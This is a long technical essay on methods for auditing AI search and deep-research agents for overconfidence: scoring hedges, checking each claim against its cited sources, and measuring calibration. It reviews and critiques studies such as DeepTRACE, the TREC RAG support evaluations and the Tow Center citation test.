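Most scorers treat a sentence without hedges as maximally confident. Gani and colleagues' prompt gives "The answer is 100." a score of 1.0, and one of Ghafouri and colleagues' prompts gives 5.0 out of 5 to "Kids get more exercise when the sun is out later in the evening." A good argument for this is that writers who have doubts can add "probably", so readers reasonably take its absence to mean the writer has none.

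At least under some conditions, the absence of a hedge is evidence about how confident the model is. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* treated "no hedge" as a marker and ranked all the markers by the model's internal confidence when it used them. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.88, which fell to 0.27 when "no hedge" was excluded. So the difference in confidence between hedged and unhedged statements was fairly consistent across tasks, but the order of the individual hedges was much less so. However, the researchers told the models to hedge whenever they were uncertain. In an ordinary search answer, a plain sentence may only reflect an encyclopaedic style.

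Giving plain sentences the top score also means that sentences with "definitely" or "without doubt" can't score higher. "Paris is the capital of France" would score the same as "This drug undoubtedly works", though the second is clearly more emphatic. Scoring plain sentences as neutral would be worse, because they would score no higher than sentences with "probably". DeepTRACE's middle label makes this mistake easy, since "Neutral" naturally describes a flat, factual sentence.

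It is most sensible to rank a plain sentence above every hedge and below explicit emphasis, which makes it a 4 on a five-point scale. Under DeepTRACE's rule, if most answers consist of plain sentences, scoring them 4 could bring the overconfidence rate close to zero, while scoring them 5 could raise it to nearly the full share of one-sided answers. An audit should therefore publish its results with both scores.

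### Rewriting the prompt for single statements

A prompt for single statements should ask only about commitment, define each level with phrases, and say what to do with plain sentences, denials and open questions. It should also keep the judge's own knowledge out of the score. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, do this by asking for a score based solely on tone, "without using any external or prior knowledge". A version with these repairs might read:

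> Rate how firmly the marked sentence commits to a view on the point it discusses. Judge the wording alone. Ignore whether the view is correct, whether a citation follows and how well the sentence reads. Use the rest of the paragraph only to see what the sentence refers to. If the sentence denies something, rate the firmness of the denial.
>
> 5: stresses certainty ("definitely", "without doubt", "proves")
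>
> 4: states the view flatly, with no hedge and no emphasis
>
> 3: leans one way ("probably", "likely", "unlikely", "suggests")
>
> 2: raises a possibility ("may", "might", "perhaps")
>
> 1: takes no position or calls the matter unknown
>
> Return only the number.

Four invented sentences show how it works:

| Sentence | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The compound slows memory loss in mice. | 4 | The claim is flat. Adding "undoubtedly" would make it a 5. |
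| The compound may slow memory loss in mice. | 2 | "May" commits the writer only to a possibility. |
| The compound is highly unlikely to help people. | 3 | This is a hedged denial. A scale based on probability words would put it near the bottom. |
| Further trials are needed to show whether the compound helps people. | 1 | The question stays open, though a hedge counter would find nothing to count. |

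The last sentence is the hardest to score. It states flatly that trials are needed, but it takes no position on whether the compound helps people, which is the point under discussion and the one the prompt is about. "No trial has tested the compound in people" would get a 4, because it makes a flat claim about the research that a source could contradict.

The prompt does not account for a caveat that appears in a separate sentence. If an answer gives five firm findings and then adds "These results are preliminary", each finding still scores 4. An auditor who thinks the caveat covers all five has to add it to each finding before scoring.

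The auditor should test any new prompt against human ratings. A random sample would contain mostly plain statements, so the test should include enough statements at each confidence level. Pei and Jurgens did something similar in their first round, where half of the findings had no hedges, 35% had one and 15% had two or more. At least two people should rate each statement, and the auditor should report the overall correlation between the judge and the raters, and how often they agree at each level. The number of statements per request can also matter. Gani and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's correlation with the survey rose from 0.436 to 0.827 when it scored 20 short sentences per request instead of one, possibly because it could compare them. The larger Gemini-2.5-Flash did about equally well either way.

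### Asking the model for a probability

The remaining option is to estimate the model's own confidence in each claim. The most direct way is to ask the model for a probability. An auditor can also use the model's word probabilities, if available, or repeat the question and check whether the claim recurs. *MetaFaith* (2025) repeats the question and has a judge compare each claim with the new answers. If 15 of 20 new answers support a claim and the other 5 contradict it, the claim scores 0.75. For a deep research agent, this method would require generating 20 more reports for every question.

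These methods can disagree about the same text. Gani and colleagues applied three of them to the written reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, as it worked through a very hard exam. Average confidence was 0.82 with a method that used the model's internal states and word probabilities, 0.61 with one that used word probabilities alone, and 0.70 with one that used repeated sampling. The model got 11% of the questions right. Some disagreement is expected because the methods use different scales, but an auditor who used only one would not know how much the result depended on that choice.

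Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, combine several of these steps. They argue that one score for a whole response is little use to someone who needs to know which sentence to trust. Their system splits a response into claims of at most 15 words and gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = α × consistency + (1 − α) × self-assessment

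Consistency is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the self-assessment is the model's stated confidence on a 14-level scale. For open models, it comes from the average probability of the words in the claim. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose it separately for each model using questions with known answers.

The last step is to rescale the scores. If claims with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, rescaling changes 0.9 to about 0.7. This also requires questions with known answers, which an auditor of deep research reports seldom has.

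Abbasli and colleagues measure success by *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, they group claims with similar confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of claims that were right, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o's error was 0.006 with their method and 0.090 with an uncorrected baseline. They write that the method beat such baselines for every model, but in their results table it raised the error from 0.046 to 0.200 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.044 to 0.123 for Mistral-7B.

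GPT-4o's good result is also weak evidence about self-reported confidence, because the best value of α in that test was 1, which gives all the weight to consistency and none to the model's own assessment. The scores were well calibrated, but they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the baseline's did.

The method did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. With GPT-4o, its error was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for simple rescaling of whole-answer scores. The model stated false claims fluently and with high confidence, and the method carried that confidence into its scores. An AI search engine that keeps finding the same bad page could fail similarly, because it would repeat the page's wrong claim each time and look consistent.

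## Checking each statement against the sources

A confidence score measures how confident a statement sounds. To find out whether the evidence justifies that confidence, an auditor has to compare the statement with the sources. In DeepTRACE, Venkit and colleagues do this with two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the answer lists. In the *citation matrix*, they mark a cell if the statement cites that source. In the *support matrix*, they mark a cell if the source's text supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. The tables differ wherever a statement cites a source that doesn't support it or fails to cite one that does.

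### Filling in the matrices

Filling in the citation matrix is mostly clerical work, since the citation numbers are already in the text. The auditor only has to decide which sentences each citation covers, because a number at the end of a paragraph might apply to the last sentence or to all of them. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) counts a citation only for the sentence that contains it, which leaves the earlier sentences uncited. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This second rule suits writers who cite once per paragraph, but it can produce several failures when a citation correctly supports only its own sentence.

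To build the support matrix, Venkit and colleagues download the text of every page and give a judge model one page and one statement at a time. The model rates the page's support for the statement as full, partial or none.

The paper's worked example has five sources and seven statements, six relevant and one filler. The table below combines both matrices. The paper's text gives the positions of six of the ten support links. The other four (source 3 for statements 2, 5 and 6, and source 2 for statement 5) are placed here to fit the paper's totals.

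| Statement | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cited, supports | | | supports | |
| 2 | | cited, supports | supports | | supports |
| 3 | cited | | cited | | |
| 4 | | cited, supports | | | |
| 5 | | supports | supports | | cited, supports |
| 6 | | | supports | cited | |
| 7 (filler) | | | | | |

The answer makes seven citations, and there are ten support links. Four cells are marked in both matrices. Three metrics follow:

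unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements = 1/6

citation accuracy = cells marked in both matrices ÷ cells marked in the citation matrix = 4/7

citation thoroughness = cells marked in both matrices ÷ cells marked in the support matrix = 4/10

Statement 3 is the only unsupported statement. It has two citations, more than any other statement, but neither cited page supports it. One of the listed pages supports statement 6, but the citation leads to a different page. This error lowers citation accuracy but doesn't change the unsupported rate.

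A system can get perfect accuracy by making a single safe citation, and perfect thoroughness by citing every source after every sentence, so neither number means much alone. Thoroughness is also low for many sensible answers. Statement 2 gets credit for only a third of its links because it cites one of the three pages that support it, though one is enough for most readers. Venkit and colleagues allow for this by treating 50% as acceptable for thoroughness and 90% for accuracy.

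A citation can be accurate only if its statement has support, which makes some of the published figures hard to reconcile. The averages for Perplexity's deep research mode imply three or four accurate citations per answer but only about one supported relevant statement in every six answers. At least one of those figures is wrong, unless most of the accurate citations belong to sentences that the filter discarded as filler.

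### What to do with partial support

The judge chooses among three labels, but each cell in the support matrix is either marked or blank. The paper gives no rule for turning "partial" into one or the other, and that choice can affect the results more than the differences between systems do.

Data from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search technology, show how much. For Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, trained assessors judged 6,742 pairs of a sentence and the passage it cited, using the same three labels. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. Their counts give these support rates under three possible rules:

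| Treatment of partial support | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as no support | 41% | 46% |
| Counts as half | 53% | 64% |
| Counts as full support | 65% | 82% |

TREC used the half-point rule and kept it the following year, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). Half a point is a reasonable compromise for ranking systems, but it hides what went wrong. A sentence may join a supported claim to an unsupported one, or make a single claim more strongly than the page does. For example, if a page reports that a compound may slow memory loss in mice, "The compound slows memory loss" has partial support. An audit of overconfidence should catch this kind of overstatement, but would miss it if partial support counted as full. An auditor should therefore keep all three labels in the matrix, publish the strict and lenient rates,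 and have the judge note whether the missing part is a fact, a limit on scope or a hedge.

### The cited source or all of them

DeepTRACE counts a statement as supported if at least one listed source backs it. Liu, Zhang and Liang require support from the statement's own citations. In the worked example, statement 6 would count as unsupported under their rule, along with statement 3, which would double the unsupported rate from one in six to two in six.

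The stricter rule measures whether readers can check a statement by following its citation. DeepTRACE's rule suits an audit of overconfidence better, because a system that found good evidence had some reason to be confident, even if it cited the wrong source. But a source list may not include everything the system used. *CiteEval* (2025) criticises metrics that judge citations only by the cited passages, since an answer can also paraphrase the user's question or draw on what the model learned in training.

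Checking every statement against every source takes a lot of work for long reports. GPT-5's deep research mode produced about 142 statements and 18 sources per answer, or roughly 2,600 cells to judge, compared with about 200 citations. Judging every cell for all 303 questions would take nearly 800,000 checks for this one product. Yet Venkit and colleagues report 80,000 support checks, the same figure they gave in 2024 for a smaller audit of much shorter answers. Either they carried the figure over or they did not fill in every cell. The difference matters because both the unsupported rate and thoroughness depend on the cells for uncited sources.

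An auditor with less money can check the cited pages first, then search the rest of the list only for statements those pages don't support. This costs much less and gives the same unsupported rate, but it doesn't measure thoroughness. The TREC assessors had to limit their checking further. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the assessors read only the first, so a sentence failed if only its second citation supported it.

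### Support from several sources together

Judging one page at a time misses statements that are supported only by two pages combined. Liu, Zhang and Liang give the example of a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a citation for each benefit. Each page supports half the sentence. If partial support counts as none, the matrix shows an unsupported statement with two inaccurate citations, even though both citations are correct and together support the whole sentence.

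Their solution is to ask an extra question about any sentence with several citations: do the cited pages, taken together, support all of it? If so, the sentence counts as supported. A citation that gives only partial support then counts as correct too, provided no other citation supports the whole sentence alone. Citation precision, their name for the share of citations that are correct, is

precision = (fully supporting citations + partly supporting citations that meet this condition) ÷ all citations

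The condition stops a system from gaining credit by adding partly relevant pages to a sentence that one page already covers. DeepTRACE has no equivalent step. An auditor can add one by giving the judge all the cited pages at once whenever no single page is enough to support the sentence.

The judge must not assume a connection that the pages don't establish, though. If one page reports that a drug lowers a protein and another reports that people with memory loss have more of that protein, together they do not show that the drug treats memory loss. Weighing pages that disagree is even harder and needs a different method from adding up the support across pages.

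### Pages that will not open

The tool Venkit and colleagues used to fetch pages returned an error for roughly 15% of web addresses, usually because of a paywall or a missing page. They left those sources out of the calculations, reasoning that users probably couldn't open them either. That is fair for dead links, but subscribers can read paywalled journal articles that the tool couldn't fetch.

Leaving out a source can change the scores even though the answer is the same. If source 2 in the worked example were behind a paywall, two accurate citations would be dropped, and citation accuracy would fall from 4/7 to 2/5. Statement 4 would lose its only support, so the unsupported rate would rise from 1/6 to 2/6. Reports that rely on paywalled research could therefore look less well supported than reports that rely on blogs.

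Researchers can estimate how much unreadable pages affect the rate by calculating it twice, once as if those pages supported every claim that cites them and once as if they supported none. In Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's AI Overviews, unreadable pages could account for about half of the claims marked as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues report broken links as a separate measure, so readers can at least see how common they are.

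Even when a page opens, the judge may receive only part of it. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters when checking whether it is on topic. They don't mention a cut when checking whether the page supports a statement, but if they used the same shortened text, the judge would have missed any evidence beyond that point.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge's support labels correlated with human labels at 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. This figure, like the one for confidence, seems to date from before GPT-5 became the judge.

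For yes-or-no labels, a correlation of 0.62 can correspond to quite different error rates. If the judge and the people each found support in half of the pairs, they would agree on 81% of them. If each found support in only a tenth, they would agree on 93%, but the people would disagree with about a third of the judge's "supported" labels. Neither DeepTRACE nor the 2024 study reports the mix of labels in the sample.

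The TREC comparison is larger and more detailed. GPT-4o and the assessors chose from three labels and agreed on 56% of pairs. Agreement was 72% on a separate set of questions, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, though some may have deferred to it. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors. It found no support in 18% of the first set of pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

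The human assessors were not always right, however. An independent person reassessed 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o's labels (0.27) than with the original assessors' (0.07), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was low in both cases, so support labels, like confidence ratings, need at least two raters per item.

Even a low error rate per cell can produce a large error in the unsupported rate. A statement counts as unsupported only if the judge finds no support in any source, so each added source is another chance for a false match. Suppose the judge wrongly finds support in 2% of cells and its errors are independent. With 4 sources, typical of an AI search engine, about 8% of truly unsupported statements would pass. With 18 sources, as in GPT-5's deep research mode, about 30% would. The judge would therefore understate the unsupported rate more for the system with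 the longer source list. To guard against this, an auditor can have people read a sample of the statements that passed because of a single uncited source.

### Source necessity

DeepTRACE also measures *source necessity*, the share of listed sources needed to support every statement that has any support. Finding the smallest set of sources that does this is a set-cover problem. Venkit and colleagues instead use the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which pairs as many statements with sources as possible without using any statement or source twice.

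Set cover and the algorithm can give different results even with two sources. Suppose source A supports both statements in an answer and source B supports only the second. Source A is enough, so source necessity should be 1/2. But the algorithm can pair A with the first statement and B with the second, which gives 2/2. The paper's own example gives 3/5, which is correct for set cover because sources 1, 2 and 3 are enough, but the algorithm would find at least four pairs. If the team ran the algorithm as described, some of the published figures for source necessity are too high. For a few dozen sources, ordinary optimisation software can usually solve the set-cover problem exactly.

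### What audits have found since 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang carried out the first large audit of this kind, before deep research agents were on sale. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained crowd workers judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

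The engines behind the first average varied widely. YouChat's citations fully supported only 11.1% of its sentences, while the other three engines averaged 65%. The audit also required a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", so some of the failures were harmless.

Liu and colleagues also found that an answer can have accurate citations and still be unhelpful. Bing Chat had the highest share of correct citations (89.5%) and the lowest ratings for usefulness. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations supported those sentences, which did not answer the question. Across the four engines, usefulness and the share of correct citations had a correlation of −0.96. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but the example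 shows why a score for citation support should not be used to measure the quality of an answer.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as deep research agents and checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who only checked that a link opened a relevant page would rarely notice a problem.

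The researchers then limited two models to different numbers of tool calls, such as searches. With GPT-5.4, the share of supported claims fell from 79% at 2 calls to 17% at 150, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 80% to 58%. The share of pages on topic stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, because a model with more pages to combine mixes up which page contained what. Another possibility is that an agent that searches more makes more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

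These results rest on less data than the paper suggests. It describes 130 queries, but every success rate in its main table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and several, such as 83.3%, can't come from 130 queries, so the number was more likely 30. For the tool-call experiment, the paper doesn't report how many citations each point is based on, and some of the percentages are consistent with a few dozen. The researchers reviewed between 50 and 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but didn't publish how often they agreed with it. They also scored a claim as unsupported when the judge was uncertain.

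The 2023 and 2026 audits differ too much for their figures to show a decline. The 39% to 77% in 2026 is most comparable to the 74.5% in 2023, since both are shares of citations, but the later audit covered long reports, used a model as the judge and allowed a citation to cover earlier sentences.

Both audits check whether sources support each statement without checking whether it is true, even though Onweller and colleagues call their result "factual accuracy". Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, argue that this is not enough for research reports. Checking citations misses uncited claims, which often combine several documents. A claim also passes if the cited page supports it, even if that page is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They therefore check each sentence against the wider scientific literature.

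Checking claims proved difficult even for specialists. The team recruited PhD-level researchers to check claims from reports on questions in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The team had introduced errors into 120 of these, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting all of them would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted at least a quarter of the altered ones.

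The specialists did much better at reviewing someone else's reasoning. Over three rounds, they compared their verdicts with those of increasingly strong AI checkers and changed their own only when the checker had better evidence. Their accuracy on the hidden claims then reached 90.9%. This suggests that an audit should show its human raters the AI checker's evidence as well as the source. Raters could defer to a checker that is wrong, but in one breakdown of the results, specialists did so on only 2.8% of the hidden claims, while a correct checker led them to fix a mistake on 22.4%.

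The team's checker, which searches for documents and then queries each one in detail, was right about 83.4% of the test claims when running on GPT-4.1. Four older checkers that match claims to search snippets were right about 52.5% to 58.5%. The team's checker cost $1.16 per claim, or about $165 for a report of 142 statements. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Excluding the altered claims, 27.0% of the test claims lacked support in the literature, but Huang and colleagues deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the rate for whole reports may be lower.

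*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing deep research reports, records support and truth separately. For each claim that could affect a comparison, a model judges whether the pages the report cited support it, using only those pages, and whether it is true, using any evidence the model can find. Under the instructions, the model must not accept a bad citation because other sources support the claim, or treat a page it couldn't fetch as a contradiction.

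One of their cases shows why two verdicts are useful. A Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column, gave its operating temperatures and claimed complete recovery of the aroma. The study it cited was about GoLo, a different process with different operating conditions. The citation was therefore wrong, but the figures could still be right for the spinning cone column. With a single "unsupported" label, an auditor couldn't distinguish this claim from one that the evidence refutes. In the hot-dog ranking, by contrast, the citation was good but the claim was false.

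So far, these checks have clearly helped only in individual cases. Wu and colleagues' overall verdicts matched a human reviewer's preference for 69 of 80 pairs of reports, both with and without feedback from the checks. They also found in an audit that the checks sometimes got publication years wrong and lowered scores because a source was inaccessible, despite the instructions.

Their labels also have a gap. A citation can be supported, partly supported, contradicted, missing or lacking "sufficient material". There is no separate label for a page that the model has read in full but that never mentions the claim. Such a page would probably fall into the last group, along with pages that wouldn't load. Pages that didn't mention the claim were the most common problem in Xu and colleagues' audit. An auditor who adopts the scheme should use separate labels for pages that omit the claim and pages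 that can't be read, because only the first kind is evidence that the answer went beyond its sources.

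## Combining confidence and support into one measure

An auditor who has confidence scores and a support matrix can combine the two. DeepTRACE combines confidence with balance instead.

### DeepTRACE's rule

Venkit and colleagues count an answer as overconfident if it is one-sided and scores 5 out of 5 for confidence. A judge model labels each statement in the answer as agreeing with the opinion implied by the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral. The answer is one-sided if no statements agree or none disagree. In the paper's worked example, three of the answer's seven statements agree and two disagree, and the answer scores 4 for confidence, so it meets neither condition.

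The researchers combined the two conditions because they found it hard to say how much confidence is acceptable for any given question. A firm answer suits a question about the boiling point of water but not one about whether zoos should exist, and there is no list of the right level of confidence for every question in between.

A product's overconfidence rate is the share of debate questions that get such an answer. Venkit and colleagues call a rate under 20% acceptable, 20% to just under 40% borderline, and 40% or more problematic. They say the bands reflect what people tolerated in their user research, but they don't explain how they derived cut-offs for a rate from sessions about individual answers. They describe the bands as illustrative and base their comparisons on the raw percentages.

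The rule doesn't use the support matrix, so an answer can be full of unsupported claims without counting as overconfident. In Copilot's Think Deeper mode, 94.8% of debate answers were one-sided and 90.2% of relevant statements had no support, but its overconfidence rate was zero because none of the one-sided answers scored 5. The rule also applies only to debate questions, so the other 135 of the 303 questions, which experts asked about their own fields, get no overconfidence score.

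Some answers are one-sided for good reason. One of the debate questions is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an answer that lists only the obstacles does what the user asked. On other questions the evidence may strongly favour one side, but a firm answer that says so would still count as a fault. Under the same definition, an answer with only neutral statements is also one-sided, because it contains nothing for or against.

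The rule is a reasonable way to count confident, one-sided answers to leading questions. But measuring whether a system sounds surer than its evidence allows requires comparing confidence with support for each statement.

### A table of confidence and support

Suppose a report contains 40 relevant statements. On the five-point scale for single statements, 30 of them score 4 or 5, which we count as confident, and 10 score 3 or lower, which we count as hedged. A judge checks each of the 40 statements against the sources and counts it as supported only if the sources fully support it.

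| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Hedged | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

Of the 30 confident statements, 12 lack support, or 40%. A reader can use this share to judge how likely it is that the sources don't support a sentence that sounds sure.

Of the 18 unsupported statements, 6 (33%) were hedged. This share measures how often the system warned the reader when it went beyond its sources.

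The two shares can change separately. If the system found better sources and 6 of the 12 unsupported confident statements gained support, the share of confident statements without support would fall to 20%. The share of unsupported statements that were hedged would rise from 33% to 50%, even though the system had added no hedges. An audit should therefore publish all four counts, which also lets readers calculate other shares, such as the 30% of all statements that were both confident and unsupported.

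A system could get a perfect result on both shares by hedging everything. To catch this, an auditor can also calculate the share of supported statements that were hedged. The report hedged 18% of its supported statements (4 of 22) and 33% of its unsupported ones, so its hedges are only a weak sign of which statements lack support. Among its confident statements, 40% were still unsupported, compared with 45% of all its statements. This difference could be due to chance. If the ten hedges had been placed at random, six or more would have fallen on unsupported statements about 23% of the time.

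A hedge can also change the support label, because a claim that is only partly supported without "may" can be fully supported once "may" is added. A well-placed hedge therefore often puts a statement in the hedged-and-supported cell, where it looks like needless caution. To measure how often the system hedged claims that needed it, the auditor should have the judge check each hedged claim again with the hedge removed. The share of confident statements that lack support doesn't have this problem, because those statements have no hedge.

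### The Tow Center's test of eight search tools

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, shows how important it is to have all four counts. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, making 1,600 queries in all. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that, when pasted into an ordinary Google search, returned the original article within the first three results. Because the researchers knew which article each excerpt came from, they could mark answers right or wrong by hand and didn't need to use support as a substitute for correctness.

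The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The overall figure includes all wrong answers, hedged or not, although Nolan's article described the tools as confidently wrong in over 60% of cases. Still, the researchers found that most of the tools rarely used phrases such as "it's possible" or admitted they couldn't find the article.

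For ChatGPT, they published enough to fill in part of the table. It answered all 200 of its queries, got 134 wrong and signalled doubt 15 times. They don't say how many of the 15 doubtful answers were wrong, but the totals set limits:

| | If all 15 doubtful answers were wrong | If none were |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 119 of 185 (64%) | 134 of 185 (72%) |
| Wrong answers that were hedged | 15 of 134 (11%) | 0 of 134 (0%) |

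So ChatGPT did badly on both questions, whichever answers it hedged.

Refusals should be counted separately. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more right answers than their free equivalents but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. A tool can lower its error rate over all queries by declining to answer, while an error rate over answers alone doesn't show how often the tool declined, so an audit should report both rates.

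The test asked for something people rarely need from a search tool and gave each tool only one attempt per excerpt, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary questions. Some publishers had also blocked some of the tools from their sites, though the researchers fairly argue that a tool that couldn't reach an article should have declined or expressed doubt. The researchers published no scale for confidence, so another team might count the doubtful answers differently.

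### When confidence is a number

The table reduces confidence to two levels. If a model states its confidence in each claim as a number, or an auditor converts its wording into one, three standard measures can use the extra detail. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that all three need only a confidence score and a verdict on correctness for each claim. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

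The first is expected calibration error, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (claims in the group ÷ all claims) × |share right − average confidence|

Figures from Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, show how it works. Sánchez gave AI agents 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. When the agents had to search a folder that also contained irrelevant files, Anthropic's Fable 5 got these results:

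| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% |
| 60–79 | 5 | 72.0% | 100% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% |
| 90–100 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Weighting each group's gap by the number of answers in the group gives an error of about 0.10. The same calculation gives about 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Of that model's 123 answers, 118 were in the top group, with an average confidence of 98.4%, but only 81.4% of those 118 were right.

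The formula ignores the direction of each gap. Fable 5 got all five answers in the 60–79 group right, so it was underconfident about them, but they still add to its error. An audit of overconfidence should therefore also report average confidence minus the share right, which for Fable 5 is 88.2% − 80.5%, or 7.7 points. The calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped. If we put all 118 in one group, it falls from 0.10 to 0.077, because the underconfident answers cancel out some of the overconfident ones.

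The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A wrong claim made with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a correct one adds 0.01. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies.

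*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counted as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The invented report shows how the three measures differ. Suppose we treat support as the outcome and read every confident statement as 90% and every hedged one as 60%. The table compares that reading with two others:

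| Confidence given to the statements | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% if confident, 60% if hedged | 0.275 | 0.318 | 0.58 |
| 55% for every statement | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| 60% if confident, 40% if hedged | 0 | 0.240 | 0.58 |

Giving every statement 55%, the report's overall rate of support, removes all the calibration error but doesn't help the reader decide which statements to check. The Brier score is slightly better when the numbers also separate supported statements from unsupported ones. AUROC is the same in the top and bottom rows because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it isn't affected by the numbers in the top row being far too high. An audit of overconfidence needs to measure the gap between confidence and support first, and use AUROC only as a supplement.

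These measures work best on individual claims. Suppose a model gives five claims 90% confidence and five others 50%, and seven of the ten are true. Its average confidence of 70% matches its accuracy, even if only two of the 90% claims and all five of the 50% claims were true. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared whole answers with single claims in biographies written by Llama3-8B-Instruct, basing confidence on how many repeated answers supported a claim. Calibration error was 5.6% for whole answers and 10.0% for single claims. The Brier score rose much more, from 3.3% to 17.8%, partly because a single claim can only be right or wrong, while a whole answer can be 70% right and exactly match a confidence of 70%.

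### When support can stand in for truth

All three measures require a judgment of whether each claim is correct. For most deep research reports, an auditor has only support labels. Using these labels in place of correctness judgments is reasonable if readers trust the source, the source doesn't contradict itself, and it is complete enough that it would include the claim if the claim were true.

Min and colleagues' test on biographies and Wikipedia comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. They argue that truth should be judged relative to a source that users consider reliable, since sources often conflict. Even so, an unsupported biography claim was often not clearly false. Of the 30 unsupported Perplexity facts they examined, 13 were contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. They inferred that another seven were wrong because a page didn't mention something it should have mentioned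 if it were true. Of the rest, five were subjective, one was irrelevant, one involved an inconsistency in Wikipedia, and three were annotators' mistakes.

The conditions are much harder to meet in AI search because the system chooses the sources that its claims are checked against. A system that finds one bad page and repeats it accurately would appear perfectly calibrated, as with the invented hot-dog ranking. An auditor can still calculate a calibration error from support labels, but should state that this error measures calibration to the sources the system picked.

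The same distinction matters when a system attaches its own confidence scores to a report. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) built a deep research agent that breaks a report into smaller questions and gives claims confidence scores as it searches. They interpret a score as how well the evidence gathered so far supports the current conclusion, not as the probability that the conclusion is true. They evaluated the search model on xBench-DeepSearch, a set of research questions, and chose calibration error as the measure because, they write, correct answers there are not always definitive. But calculating calibration error, like calculating accuracy, requires judging whether each answer is correct. Their model's normalised calibration error was 0.34, a small improvement on the 0.36 of Claude 4 Sonnet, the best alternative.

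### The biography test and mislabelled answers

A small test from September 2026 shows the effect of wrong verdicts. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Without seeing the confidence scores, Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with up to the first 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article. After corrections, 83 claims were supported, 5 were contradicted and 12 had insufficient evidence.

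Average confidence was 0.919 on the supported claims and 0.830 on the contradicted ones. The model usually gave a supported claim more confidence than a contradicted one (AUROC 0.884), but the average gap was small, and a reader would probably find 83% reassuring. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90.

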